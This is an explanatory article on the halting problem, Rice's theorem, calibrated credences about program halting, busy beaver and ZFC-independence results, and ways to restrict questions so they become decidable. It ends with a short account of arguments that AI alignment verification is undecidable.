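# Undecidability, computational irreducibility and what learned program predictors can know

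## Halting, program properties and calibrated credences

The halting problem is to determine, from a program's text and its input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. It is the standard example of an undecidable problem, a class of yes-or-no questions that no single algorithm answers correctly in every case. Many other questions about programs are undecidable too. Some programs that do reach a result seem to have no method for getting it much faster than running every step, a property called computational irreducibility.

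These limits apply to answers given with certainty. A person or a trained model can still assign a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) to the claim that a particular program halts, and some credences are better than others. Computability theory, the philosophy of probability and, recently, experiments with language models all bear on what credence a reasoner with limited time should hold and how much a predictor can learn about programs from examples.

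### Programs, steps and halting

A program is a finite text of instructions that a machine can follow without judgment. Proving anything about all programs requires fixing the machine that runs them, usually the one Turing (1936) described in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and an unlimited tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol. It scans one square at a time. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction to move by one square, and the next state. Carrying out one rule is one step. Turing argued that these operations cover everything a human clerk does when calculating on paper. General-purpose programming languages, given unlimited memory, compute exactly the same functions as Turing machines, so the terms "program" and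 "Turing machine" are interchangeable below.

A machine halts when it reaches a rule that stops it. Here is a tiny one, which starts in state A on a blank tape:

- in state A on a blank square, write 1, move right, go to state B;
- in state B on a blank square, write 1, move left, go to state A;
- in state A on a 1, halt.

It halts at its third step. If "left" is changed to "right", it never halts, because every square it reaches is blank and it keeps writing 1s and moving along the tape.

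### Why no algorithm decides halting

Suppose someone had an algorithm H that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly answers "halts" or "runs forever". The now-standard argument, as Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, present it, turns H against itself:

1. Write a program q that takes a program p as its input and uses H to find out whether p halts when its input is p's own text.
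2. If H answers "halts", q goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs forever", q stops at once.
3. Run q on its own text. If H's answer for this case is "halts", q loops. If the answer is "runs forever", q stops. H is wrong either way, so no such H exists.

The argument is called diagonal because it uses the diagonal of a grid. The grid lists all programs down the side and the same programs, as inputs, along the top, and each cell records whether the row's program halts on the column's input. Given any program as input, q does the opposite of what that program's diagonal cell records. The row for q therefore differs from every row of the grid in at least one cell, although the grid was supposed to contain every program.

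Christopher Strachey (1965) expressed the halting contradiction in a routine of a few lines in a letter to *The Computer Journal*. He wrote that Turing had explained a proof to him in a railway carriage in 1953, and that he had promptly forgotten it. This argument is not in Turing's 1936 paper, and neither is the word "halt". Turing's machines were meant to run forever, printing the digits of a real number. He proved that no machine can tell, for every machine, whether it will print infinitely many digits or whether it will ever print a given symbol. Hamkins and Nenu find the self-referential halting argument in Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook and the phrase "halting problem" in Martin Davis's 1958 book. They still think Turing deserves qualified credit, since the symbol-printing problem is almost the same as the halting problem.

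The theorem rules out an algorithm that decides halting for all programs, but it does not make halting undecidable for any single program. For a single program, one of two trivial algorithms (always answer "halts" or always answer "runs forever") is correct. The program q is a counterexample to H in particular, and a different candidate algorithm would fail on a different program.

### Halting can be confirmed, running forever often cannot

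If a program halts, an observer can confirm this by running it for long enough. Running a program cannot confirm in the same way that it runs forever, because after a million steps without a halt, the observer knows only that it did not halt within a million steps.

An observer can detect some endless runs by recording the machine's configurations. If the machine returns to exactly the same state, tape and position, it will repeat itself forever. The hard cases, as Hamkins and Nenu point out, are programs that run forever without repeating. They describe a program that searches for ever larger twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two. Suppose it is adapted to stop when it finds a pair above some bound. If no such pair exists, it will work through larger and larger numbers forever without repeating a configuration. The marching machine above doesn't repeat a configuration either, yet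 a short argument proves that it never halts. It can therefore still be possible to prove that a non-repeating program runs forever, but someone has to find the proof.

No method can find a proof of non-halting for every program that runs forever. If a procedure eventually confirmed every such program and never confirmed one that halts, we could decide whether any program halts by running the procedure alongside it. Eventually either the program would halt or the procedure would confirm that it runs forever. But no algorithm can decide halting for every program, so no such procedure exists.

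For some questions, a finite run can't confirm even a positive answer. Turing's own question, whether a machine prints infinitely many digits, is strictly harder than halting. A finite run can show that the machine has printed a billion digits, but not that it will keep printing them.

### Rice's theorem

Halting is one of many undecidable properties of programs. A semantic property is a property of what a program computes, as opposed to how its text is written. For example, "outputs 5 for at least one input" is semantic, while "contains the digit 5" is textual, and anyone can check it by reading the program. A program that prints the sum of 2 and 3 has the first property but not the second.

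Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that every semantic property of programs is undecidable unless all programs have it or none do. He stated the result for the sets of numbers that programs can output. If some of these sets have a property and others lack it, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether its output set has the property.

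A reduction from halting shows why. Take the property of outputting 5 for at least one input, and suppose an algorithm decided it. Given any program p and input x, write a new program r that runs p on x, throws the result away, and then outputs 5. If p halts on x, r outputs 5. If p runs forever, r never gets that far. Deciding whether r ever outputs 5 would therefore decide whether p halts on x, which is impossible. For any other semantic property, replace the final instruction with a program that has the property. (This assumes that a program with no output at all lacks the property. If it has the property, run the same argument on the opposite property.)

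Questions about how a program runs, rather than what it computes, fall outside Rice's theorem but can still be undecidable. The University of Waterloo's *The Halting Problem* gives the example of whether a program will ever execute line 26. This property isn't semantic, because two programs can compute the same function while only one reaches its line 26. But the halting problem reduces to this question if we put a program's final instruction on line 26. Rice added that special methods will exist for particular functions, and restricting the programs or the number of steps can make a question decidable.

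### Credence in a fact that is already fixed

A program with a fixed input and no source of randomness either halts or doesn't, so a credence of 0.7 that it halts expresses uncertainty about a fact that is already fixed. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two reasons someone might be unsure what a computer will output. They may not know its input, perhaps because a coin toss decided it. Or they may know the input and the algorithm but not have done the computation, for example when the computer reports whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even. Thinking alone will settle the question about the digit but will never reveal how the coin fell. The second kind of uncertainty, about facts already fixed by what one knows but not yet worked out, is called logical uncertainty.

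For someone who hasn't computed the 87,653rd digit of pi, 0.5 is the sensible credence that it is odd, because odd and even digits appear about equally often and nobody knows a quick rule for guessing which comes next. The credence describes the reasoner's knowledge rather than the digit itself. A laptop can find the digit in well under a second, after which 0.5 is indefensible. Bloom and Demski's *Logical Uncertainty* uses the googolth digit (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros), which no feasible computation can find, so 0.5 remains the sensible credence.

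Ignorance does not always justify a credence of 0.5. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) write in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* that if a statement belongs to a class that has been true 25% of the time, and there is no time to look further, the credence should be close to 0.25. Their example is a power of 3 so large that probably nobody will ever learn its first digit. The share of powers of 3 that begin with a 1 tends to $\log_{10} 2$, about 30.1%, so 0.301 is a reasonable credence that this one does.

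### Why the ordinary laws of probability do not cover it

By the usual laws of probability, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is odd. That is a truth of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain that the digit is odd. If the digit is even, the same reasoning forces the credence in "odd" to 0. Either way, the laws forbid a credence of 0.5. They assume a logically omniscient reasoner, one that already knows every consequence of its beliefs.

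The requirement is severe for programs. When a program halts, the complete step-by-step record of its run amounts to a proof in ordinary arithmetic that it halts. An omniscient reasoner therefore has credence 1 in the halting of every program that halts, even one that takes a googol steps.

The statistician Leonard Savage illustrated the difficulty with a bet on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, the bettor would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking thought the problem was entirely general, and Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, builds on Hacking's answer. A classic defense of the probability laws is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that loses money in every possible world. For Pettigrew, the worlds that count are those the person has not yet ruled out by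 observation or reasoning, whether or not they are logically possible. In his example, a first-year logic student is about to check a formula with a truth table. The formula is a logical truth, but the student isn't irrational for doubting it until the table is done.

For the digit of pi, this permits credences of 0.5 in "odd" and 0.5 in "even", but not 0.5 in one and 0.6 in the other. Someone with the second pair of credences would pay almost $1.10 for two bets that together return exactly $1, and could recognize the loss in advance without knowing any digits of pi.

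Bloom and Demski give an argument meant to show how strange nonzero credence in a falsehood can be. Either "the digit is odd" or "the digit is even" is false, and a false statement of arithmetic implies anything, including that the bettor will win a billion dollars. If the bettor gives each statement credence one half, the bet seems to be worth half a billion. The argument apparently relies on describing the statement only as "the false one". The bettor knows that whichever statement is false implies everything, but can't derive the win from either particular statement without first computing the digit.

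Pettigrew's rule permits very different credences, such as 0.99 for "odd" and 0.01 for "even", or 0.5 for each. Garrabrant and colleagues go further with logical inductors, computable processes whose credences no efficient betting strategy can exploit without limit. Comparing credences with outcomes is a more direct check.

### Scoring credences

A predictor is calibrated if a fraction p of the claims to which it gives credence p turn out to be true. If claims given 30% credence come true 80% of the time, the predictor is badly calibrated. Resolution is how well the credences separate true claims from false ones, and a perfectly calibrated predictor can have none.

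Two scores reward both qualities at once, and for both a lower score is better. The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist whose paper was Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, is the average squared error. With $p_i$ the credence that program $i$ halts, and $x_i$ equal to 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - x_i)^2 .$$

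Log loss is the average of $-\ln$ of the credence that the predictor gave to the actual outcome. Log loss and squared error are both proper scores, which means that a predictor gets its best expected score, calculated from its own credence, by reporting that credence. If its credence is $q$ and it reports $p$, its expected squared error is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is smallest at $p = q$. Absolute error is not proper, because a predictor with a credence of 0.7 would minimize its expected error by reporting 1.

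In a hypothetical set of ten programs, five halt and five provably run forever. A constant predictor assigns each program the base rate, 0.5, as its probability of halting. A sorting predictor assigns 0.8 to five programs, four of which halt, and 0.2 to the other five, one of which halts. Both predictors are perfectly calibrated. An overconfident predictor sorts the programs into the same two groups but assigns them 0.99 and 0.01.

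| Predictor | Credences in halting | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5 for all ten | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| Sorting | 0.8 for five, 0.2 for five | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| Overconfident | 0.99 for five, 0.01 for five | 0.196 | 0.929 |

The sorting predictor's squared error is 0.04 on eight programs and 0.64 on the two it gets wrong, which averages to 0.16. It is as well calibrated as the constant predictor, so calibration can't explain its lead. The overconfident predictor has a better Brier score than the constant one but a worse log loss. The Brier penalty for an error on one program is at most 1, while the log loss penalty grows without limit as the credence in the true outcome approaches 0. If a predictor gives credence 0 to halting and the program halts, its log loss is infinite.

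The Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{calibration error} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, here 0.25, and is the same for every predictor. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows how to get the other two parts, calibration error and resolution, by comparing forecasts. The first step is to replace each credence with the fraction of programs with that credence that halted. For the overconfident predictor, this changes 0.99 to 0.8 and 0.01 to 0.2, and lowers the score from 0.196 to 0.160. The drop of 0.036 is its calibration error. Its resolution is 0.09, the difference between 0.160 and the constant predictor's score of 0.250. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split to proper scores in general and shows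 that better-informed forecasts gain in resolution.

The two faults also differ in how easily they can be fixed. Statistical correction after the fact can always fix calibration in principle, as the forecast researchers Zhu and Ebert note, but it can't improve resolution. Correcting the overconfident predictor only requires changing the probability assigned to each of its two groups, whereas the constant predictor puts all ten programs in one group, so changing that group's probability can't distinguish between them.

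## What undecidability rules out for a probabilistic predictor

The halting theorem concerns algorithms that answer "halts" or "runs forever". A predictor that outputs a credence can avoid choosing between these answers by giving an intermediate value. A slightly modified diagonal argument still applies to it and also gives a lower bound on its error.

### A program that defeats a given predictor

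Let c be a computable predictor, meaning an algorithm that takes the text of any program, always finishes, and returns a credence that the program halts. Build a program D that does the following:

1. D reconstructs its own text. (It can do this by storing most of the text as data and copying it out, the same trick that lets some programs print themselves.)
2. D runs c on that text and gets the credence c(D).
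3. If c(D) is below 1/2, D halts. Otherwise D enters an endless loop.

Call the credence p. If p is below 1/2, D halts and the squared error is $(1-p)^2$, which is more than 1/4. If p is 1/2 or more, D loops and the squared error is $p^2$, which is at least 1/4. The log loss is at least one bit in both cases. (One bit is $\ln 2$, or 0.693 on the natural-log scale used earlier.)

| c(D) | What D does | Brier score | Log loss in bits |
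|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | halts | 0.980 | 6.64 |
| 0.40 | halts | 0.360 | 1.32 |
| 0.50 | loops | 0.250 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | loops | 0.810 | 3.32 |

Answering 1/2 attains both minimums. A predictor that gives 1/2 to every program therefore never scores worse than 1/4, and no computable predictor can guarantee a better worst case.

It doesn't help c to pick its credence partly at random, using a fixed number of coin tosses. D can work through every possible sequence of tosses, compute c's average credence m, and then halt if m is below 1/2 and loop otherwise. With x equal to 1 if D halts and 0 if it loops, c's expected squared error is $(m-x)^2$ plus the variance of its credence, so it is still at least 1/4. The logical inductors of Garrabrant and colleagues can't overcome this kind of self-reference either, and their credences in such claims approach the threshold, which is 1/2 here.

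A bad score on D alone would hardly matter in an average over many programs, but c can also fail on many variants of D. *Generic Algorithms for Halting Problem and Optimal Machines Revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) describes a programming language in which each program has a first part that marks its own end, followed by any string of bits as data. If the first part contains D's instructions, and they include the data when they reconstruct the program's text, c scores badly on every program that begins with that first part. If the first part has m bits, these programs make up a share $2^{-m}$ of all programs at every greater length, so c's error rate can't shrink to zero as programs get longer.

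That guaranteed share is tiny. The first part has to contain c, so if c takes 1,000 bits and can't be compressed, the share is below $2^{-1000}$. The result also depends on the language. Bienvenu and colleagues note that for Turing machines whose tape ends on one side, an algorithm can be right about a share of the n-state machines that tends to 1 as n grows, because most of these machines soon fall off the end of the tape. This argument doesn't apply to a tape that is unlimited in both directions. So the diagonal argument guarantees a bad score on particular programs without determining how good the average score can be.

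### What a larger time budget changes

D runs c first, so D takes longer to halt or enter its loop than c takes to answer. If c simulates D, the simulated D begins by running c, which begins by simulating D, and so on. c reaches its step limit, however large, before the first simulated copy of c returns an answer.

A predictor with a larger budget can get D right. Suppose, for illustration, that c always answers within a million steps and a second predictor may use ten million. The second predictor can run D, check which credence c returns and whether D then halts or enters its loop, and give a correct credence of exactly 1 or 0. The same construction yields a new program that defeats the second predictor. A third predictor with more time can get that program right, but the construction also works against the third predictor, and against every other computable predictor.

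Predicting D doesn't always require extra time. If c gives 0.5 to every program, the D built from it compares 0.5 with 1/2 and loops, as anyone reading D can see at once. c fails on D because D contains c and is built to go against c's output, so D may still be easy for every other predictor.

### Convergence without a deadline

A predictor that may revise its credence as it computes can do something no fixed predictor can: it can approach the truth about every program. Let its credence after t steps be

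$$c_t(p) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p \text{ has halted within } t \text{ steps,} \\ \dfrac{1}{t+2} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The credence converges to the right answer whether or not p halts. It jumps to 1 at the step where p halts and stays there, and if p runs forever, it falls from 1/2 toward 0.

No computable function can give, for each program, a deadline after which the predictor's credence stays on the correct side of 1/2. If one could, an algorithm could decide halting by computing the deadline, running the predictor for that many steps, and checking which side of 1/2 the credence was on. No algorithm decides halting, so no such function exists. The argument doesn't depend on the formula $1/(t+2)$, so it applies to every computable process whose credences about halting converge to the truth.

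The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state, two-symbol Turing machine takes before halting, among those that halt when started on a blank tape. It comes from the busy beaver game, which the mathematician Tibor Radó invented in 1962 (Quanta Magazine, 2025). An n-state machine still running after BB(n) steps will never stop, so BB(n) is the best possible deadline for these machines. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, point out that BB must grow faster than any computable function, since a computable upper bound on BB would serve as a deadline and solve the halting problem.

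The first four busy beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and the fifth is 47,176,870. On the five-state machine that runs for that many steps, the converging predictor does badly for almost the whole run. One step before the halt, its credence in halting is about 1 in 47 million, which would give it a log loss of more than 25 bits if it were scored then. A slower decay would reduce this loss but raise the loss on machines that run forever. A predictor can therefore converge on every program and still have very inaccurate credences at any moment when someone has to use them.

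### Why calibration survives

A constant predictor that gives every program the population's base rate is calibrated on any finite population of programs. Undecidability doesn't prevent this, because the predictor only outputs one number.

A predictor needs only a rough estimate of the base rate. If the true share of halting programs is 0.65 and the predictor predicts 0.66, its calibration error adds only 0.0001 to its Brier score. The estimate must be for a specified population of programs, because in the languages that Bienvenu and colleagues study, the share of programs of up to n bits that halt does not converge as n grows.

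Undecidability limits resolution. A predictor that reports whole percentages sorts all programs into at most 101 groups. If its resolution were perfect, each group would contain only programs that halt or only programs that run forever. A table of at most 101 entries, recording which kind each group contains, would then turn the predictor into an algorithm that decides halting. No such algorithm exists, so at least one group must contain both kinds.

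A predictor can still have substantial resolution. In an invented population of 1,000 programs, 600 halt within a million steps, 50 halt later and 350 never halt. A predictor that runs each program for a million steps can give credence 1 to the 600 that halt. If it knows from earlier experience what share of the remaining programs eventually halt, it can give each of them 50/400, or 0.125. It is then calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.044, compared with 0.228 for a predictor that gives 0.65 to every program. It can improve only by separating the 50 late halters from the 350 programs that never halt. No computable method can do this for all programs, but undecidability doesn't determine how much of the separation is possible.

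### How much halting information fits in a predictor

Undecidability sets no limit on predicting those 1,000 programs alone. Some table lists the correct answer for each of them, and an algorithm that looks answers up in that table makes no errors, even if nobody knows which table is correct. For a finite population, the limit is how much information the predictor must contain.

A full table of which programs halt can be compressed into a count of how many halt. There are 1,048,575 programs of up to 19 bits (counting the empty one), so a table with one bit per program takes about a million bits, while the count fits in 20. Someone who knows the count can recover the table by running all the programs in parallel until that many have stopped, then concluding that the others never will.

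Gregory Chaitin packed the same information into a probability. Choose a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, in a language where every program marks its own end. The chance that the resulting program halts is Chaitin's halting probability,

$$\Omega = \sum_{p \text{ halts}} 2^{-|p|},$$

where $|p|$ is the length of p in bits. The first n binary digits of Ω are enough to decide halting for every program of up to n bits. Run all programs in parallel, and each time one halts, add its $2^{-|p|}$ to a running total. Wait until the total reaches the number given by those n digits. Any program of up to n bits that is still running will never halt, because its halting would add at least $2^{-n}$ and push the total above Ω.

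This compression can't go much further. A predictor with a description of k bits cannot be right about every program of up to n bits once n exceeds k by more than a constant, and this holds however long the predictor takes to answer. The proof resembles the diagonal argument:

1. Suppose a k-bit predictor puts every program of up to n bits on the correct side of 1/2.
2. Write a program R that contains the predictor. R finds the programs of up to n bits with credence above 1/2, runs them all to the end, and collects their outputs.
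3. R then prints the first string that is not among the outputs.
4. No program of up to n bits prints this string, so R must be longer than n bits. But R consists of the predictor's k bits, some fixed instructions, and a record of how far n exceeds k, which takes few bits. So n can't be much larger than k.

Bienvenu and colleagues give a similar proof for the count of halting programs, which takes n bits to describe, minus at most a constant that depends on the programming language.

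A trained neural network is a predictor of this kind, and its description consists of its weights and the code that runs them. The weights of a hypothetical network with a trillion 8-bit weights take up one terabyte. However it is trained, a network of that size cannot correctly predict halting for every program much longer than a terabyte.

Training can make the true limit much lower, because the limit depends on the length of the predictor's shortest description. Suppose a 100-kilobyte script, including its random seed, generates programs, runs each for a limited time to label it, and trains the network from scratch on the results. Running the script again reproduces the weights, so the script fully describes the network in 800,000 bits. The network can't correctly decide halting for every program much longer than that, however many weights it has.

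In practice, time runs out long before either limit matters. The short description is useless to anyone in a hurry, because turning the count or the digits of Ω into answers means waiting for the last halting program to stop. That wait grows like the busy beaver numbers. A six-state machine has twelve rules, each with 28 possible contents, so about 58 bits describe it. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, a page on a wiki for busy beaver research, gives the best lower bound for the longest run of such a machine, which a contributor called mxdys established in June 2025:

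$$BB(6) > 10\uparrow\uparrow 10\uparrow\uparrow 10\uparrow\uparrow 8 .$$

Here $10\uparrow\uparrow 8$ is a tower of eight 10s, each the exponent of the one below it. Its value is the height of a second tower of 10s, whose value is the height of a third.

A lookup table gives its answers at once but needs one bit for every program. The terabyte network could store a complete table only for programs of up to 41 bits, and a six-state machine takes 58. Filling in the table would also require the correct answers, and no computer can run the six-state record holder long enough to see it halt. The bound on BB(6) rests on a proof about how that machine behaves. A predictor that is right about machines like this has to use their structure, as the proof does.

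### One program and one set of axioms

Undecidability is a property of a class of programs, while independence, which people often confuse with it, concerns one program and one set of axioms. A program's halting is independent of the axioms if they prove neither that it halts nor that it runs forever. Because halting is undecidable, no algorithm can find a proof of non-halting for every program that runs forever, so every sound set of axioms that an algorithm can list leaves some program's halting unsettled.

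Yedidia and Aaronson describe such a program for ZFC, the set theory that serves as the standard foundation of mathematics. Their machine Z lists the statements ZFC can prove, one by one, and halts if it reaches 0 = 1, so it runs forever if and only if ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent ZFC can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that Z runs forever. If what ZFC proves about halting is true, it can't prove that Z halts either.

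A program whose halting is independent of ZFC never halts, so independence doesn't call for a credence of 0.5. If the program did halt, ZFC could prove it from the record of its run. Anyone who is sure of the independence should be equally sure that the program runs forever, although their reasons must go beyond ZFC. For Z, adding the axiom "ZFC is consistent" is enough to prove that it never halts. A credence of 0.001 that Z halts therefore amounts to a small doubt about the consistency of ZFC, which is reasonable.

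A long failure to find a proof isn't by itself evidence of independence. Before the 1990s, nobody could prove that a program searching for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would run forever. The proof of the theorem showed that it would.

The information bound also applies to axioms, because an algorithm that searches for proofs is a predictor whose description includes the axioms. Yedidia and Aaronson quote Chaitin, who wanted someone to write set theory as a program so that he could put an upper limit on how many bits of Ω it could settle. He suggested 96,000 as a possible figure. Yedidia and Aaronson responded instead with a 7,910-state Turing machine for which ZFC can't settle whether it halts. If such a machine has n states, ZFC can't prove the value of BB(n) either, since running the machine for BB(n) steps would settle whether it halts.

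Later machines are much smaller. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the records, of which these are the main ones:

| States | Date | Discoverer |
|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel |
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade |
| 335 | October 11, 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid |
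| 254 | October 13, 2026 | Mira, with ChatGPT |
| 230 | October 19, 2026 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT |
| 215 | October 21, 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

The smallest known machine whose halting ZFC cannot settle therefore has 215 states. Reshetnikov used Claude to formalize the result for the proof checker Rocq, and BusyBeaverWiki also credits Glazer with checking it by computer in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The 7,910-state machine, by contrast, relies on a result by the logician Harvey Friedman that has no published proof. The list is for ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, but the records are the same for both because that axiom doesn't change which machines one can prove never halt.

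A smaller machine from November 2026 has 192 states and halts exactly if New Foundations, a different set theory, is inconsistent, according to a post by theHigherGeometer (2026). If New Foundations is consistent, it cannot prove that this machine runs forever. The machine isn't a record for ZFC, because ZFC can prove that New Foundations is consistent and therefore that the machine never halts.

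The smallest machine for which ZFC can't settle whether it halts has between 6 and 215 states. The lower limit follows from the proof of BB(5), which settled the question for every machine with five states or fewer. Aaronson had conjectured that 20 states would be enough for independence from ZFC. After the new bound on BB(6) in 2025, he wrote in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he had no idea where independence begins, but that he ought to lower his guess.

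## Choosing a question about a program that can be settled

Undecidability concerns questions about all programs, with no limit on time or memory. People who need an answer can usually change the question, though each way of doing so gives something up. They can set a time limit, restrict the memory or the inputs, use a language in which every program terminates, accept "unknown" as an answer, or ask about only one program.

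A short search program can illustrate all five. It checks the even numbers from 4 upward and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, no such number exists and the program runs forever. The conjecture was still open in November 2026, when *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) used a version of this program as an example. That version performs a forbidden operation instead of halting, because the paper is about gatekeepers that decide whether a program written by an AI system may run.

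### A time limit

Anyone can find out whether a program halts within T steps by running it for T steps. This question has a definite answer for every program, so a predictor's credences can always be scored, at least in principle. However, the answer doesn't cover anything after step T. Pérez-Acle's time-limited test found the Goldbach program still running at every limit from ten steps to a million, by which point the program had checked the even numbers up to 2,000,004. The test found that a similar program, which looks for a square of at least one million, halted at step 1,001.

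The other price is time. In binary, a limit of a million steps takes 20 digits to write, and each further digit doubles the limits that one can write. A limit of $2^{100}$ steps takes only 101 digits, but a computer that runs a billion steps per second would need about 40 trillion years to reach it. Running the program therefore takes exponential time in the length of the question. (If T were written as a row of T tally marks, the question would be as long as the run, and the same method would count as fast.)

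Reading the program is sometimes quicker than running it. Earlier computations found no counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture below $4 \times 10^{18}$, so the answer for the Goldbach program is "no" for any step limit it would reach before passing that number. But no checker can be both quick and correct for every program. Suppose a checker D always correctly determines whether a program halts within T steps. For each T, the diagonal construction used earlier gives a program $d_T$ that runs D on its own text, then loops forever if D answers "yes" and halts at once if D answers "no".

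D is correct only if it answers "no", and does so too late for $d_T$ to halt before the limit. D must therefore run for about T steps on this question, up to a constant factor for the overhead of running D inside another program. The text of $d_T$ grows only with the number of digits in T, so the time D needs grows exponentially with the length of the question. Pérez-Acle notes that such time-limited questions are complete for exponential time, which means every problem solvable in exponential time can be translated efficiently into one of them.

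He also built such programs against eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each program for the whole limit was always right, and the other seven, including one that ran it for half the limit, were wrong every time.

This is a worst case, and random programs are much easier to test. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million of them and found that 1.6% performed the forbidden operation. Among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, an eight-step test missed 30.2% of those that did, and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none at any program length, excluding programs whose behavior he couldn't determine.

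### Finite memory and finite inputs

A machine with m bits of memory has at most $2^m$ configurations. If it runs for more than $2^m$ steps, it must have repeated a configuration, so it will never halt. Halting is therefore decidable for every real computer, but the general method may take $2^m$ steps. If the Goldbach program stores three 64-bit numbers (the even number, a candidate prime and a trial divisor), those alone have $2^{192}$ possible combinations, or about $6 \times 10^{57}$. Pérez-Acle also shows that a checker that is right about every program with m bits of memory must itself have roughly m bits or more.

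Limiting the memory can also change the answer. On many computers, a 64-bit counter that passes its largest value starts again at 0. Since 0 is not the sum of two primes, a Goldbach program with such a counter will halt when it reaches 0, if it hasn't halted already. We therefore know that the 64-bit version halts, but we learn nothing about Goldbach's conjecture from this.

Restricting the inputs helps only if each run is certain to halt. A function that takes one even number and checks whether it is the sum of two primes always halts, so we can settle the question for any finite list of even numbers by running the function on each. The results don't extend to numbers outside the list.

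### A language in which every program terminates

Some languages allow a loop only if the number of repetitions is fixed before the loop begins, so every program in such a language halts. The open-ended Goldbach search can't be written in one of these languages, but a search up to a given number N can.

No language of this kind can express every program that always halts. In particular, such a language can't express its own interpreter, a program that runs any program in the language. If it could, we could write a program that takes a program's text, runs that program on its own text, and adds 1 to the result. Given its own text, this new program would have to return one more than the number it returns, which is impossible.

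Guaranteed termination doesn't make every other question about a program decidable either. Asking whether the limited search finds no counterexample for every N is the same as asking whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. More generally, Pérez-Acle shows how to turn any program p into a program q that takes a number n, runs p for n steps, and returns 1 if p has halted and 0 if it hasn't. Program q always terminates, but it returns 0 for every n if and only if p never halts.

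### An analyzer that may answer "unknown"

Practical program analysis handles Rice's theorem mainly by not giving a definite answer for some programs. An analyzer is sound if its definite answers are always correct, so it can answer "unknown" in difficult cases and remain sound.

Many analyzers replace exact values with coarser descriptions. Suppose an analyzer tracks only whether a number is odd or even. If a program starts at 0, keeps adding 2 and halts only if it reaches 7, the analyzer can prove that it never halts, because the number is always even. If the program instead starts at 10 and halts only if it reaches 8, it never halts either, but the analyzer must answer "unknown" because 8 is also even. Tracking whether the number is increasing would settle this case but make the analysis more complicated. For the Goldbach program, a sound analyzer has to answer "unknown" unless it can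 prove or refute the conjecture.

How much an analyzer misses depends on the property. Pérez-Acle tried sound methods on all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small test language. The methods certified 98.2% of the programs when the question was whether the forbidden operation ever occurs. When the question was whether a program's published output depends on a secret, they certified only 42.6% of the programs whose behavior he could settle.

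Every sound analyzer fails to certify some safe program. One such program searches for a certificate from the analyzer that the program itself is safe, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. The analyzer can't certify this program, so the search never succeeds and the program is safe. This program is only slightly longer than the analyzer.

Software engineers accept this kind of loss. Pérez-Acle's examples include the verifier for eBPF, a system for running small extension programs inside an operating system's kernel. The verifier rejects any program it can't prove safe. In proof-carrying code, the program's author supplies a proof of safety and the recipient only has to check it. Other systems don't try to predict what a program will do. The cryptocurrency network Ethereum limits how much computation each transaction can use, and a runtime monitor lets a program run but blocks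 a forbidden operation when the program attempts it.

### One named program

Undecidability doesn't apply to a single program such as the Goldbach program, but finding out whether that program halts means settling the conjecture. We also give up a general method, since a proof about this program may not help with the next one. Programmers often have an easier task, because they have some reason to think the program they wrote will finish, and they may be able to turn that reason into a proof.

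A single program is also a poor test of a predictor. If someone assigns a probability of 0.01 to the Goldbach program halting, and it halts, we can compute a log loss, but we can't tell from one case whether the person is calibrated.

### The argument that alignment is undecidable

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Several researchers have argued from Rice's theorem that no one can verify alignment in general. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, reduced the halting problem to the question of whether a program will harm humans. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, framed the argument around a judge, a program that takes an AI system's input and output and accepts or rejects the output. They assume the judge already encodes human values, and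 ask whether a verifier could tell, for any AI system, if the judge would accept the system's output on every input.

The proof reuses the earlier reduction for Rice's theorem, replacing the number 5 with an output that the judge accepts. For any program p and input x, we can write an AI system that runs p on x and then answers every question with that output. If p runs forever on x, the system never answers, so it meets the judge's standard exactly when p halts on x. A verifier that was right about every such system would therefore decide the halting problem.

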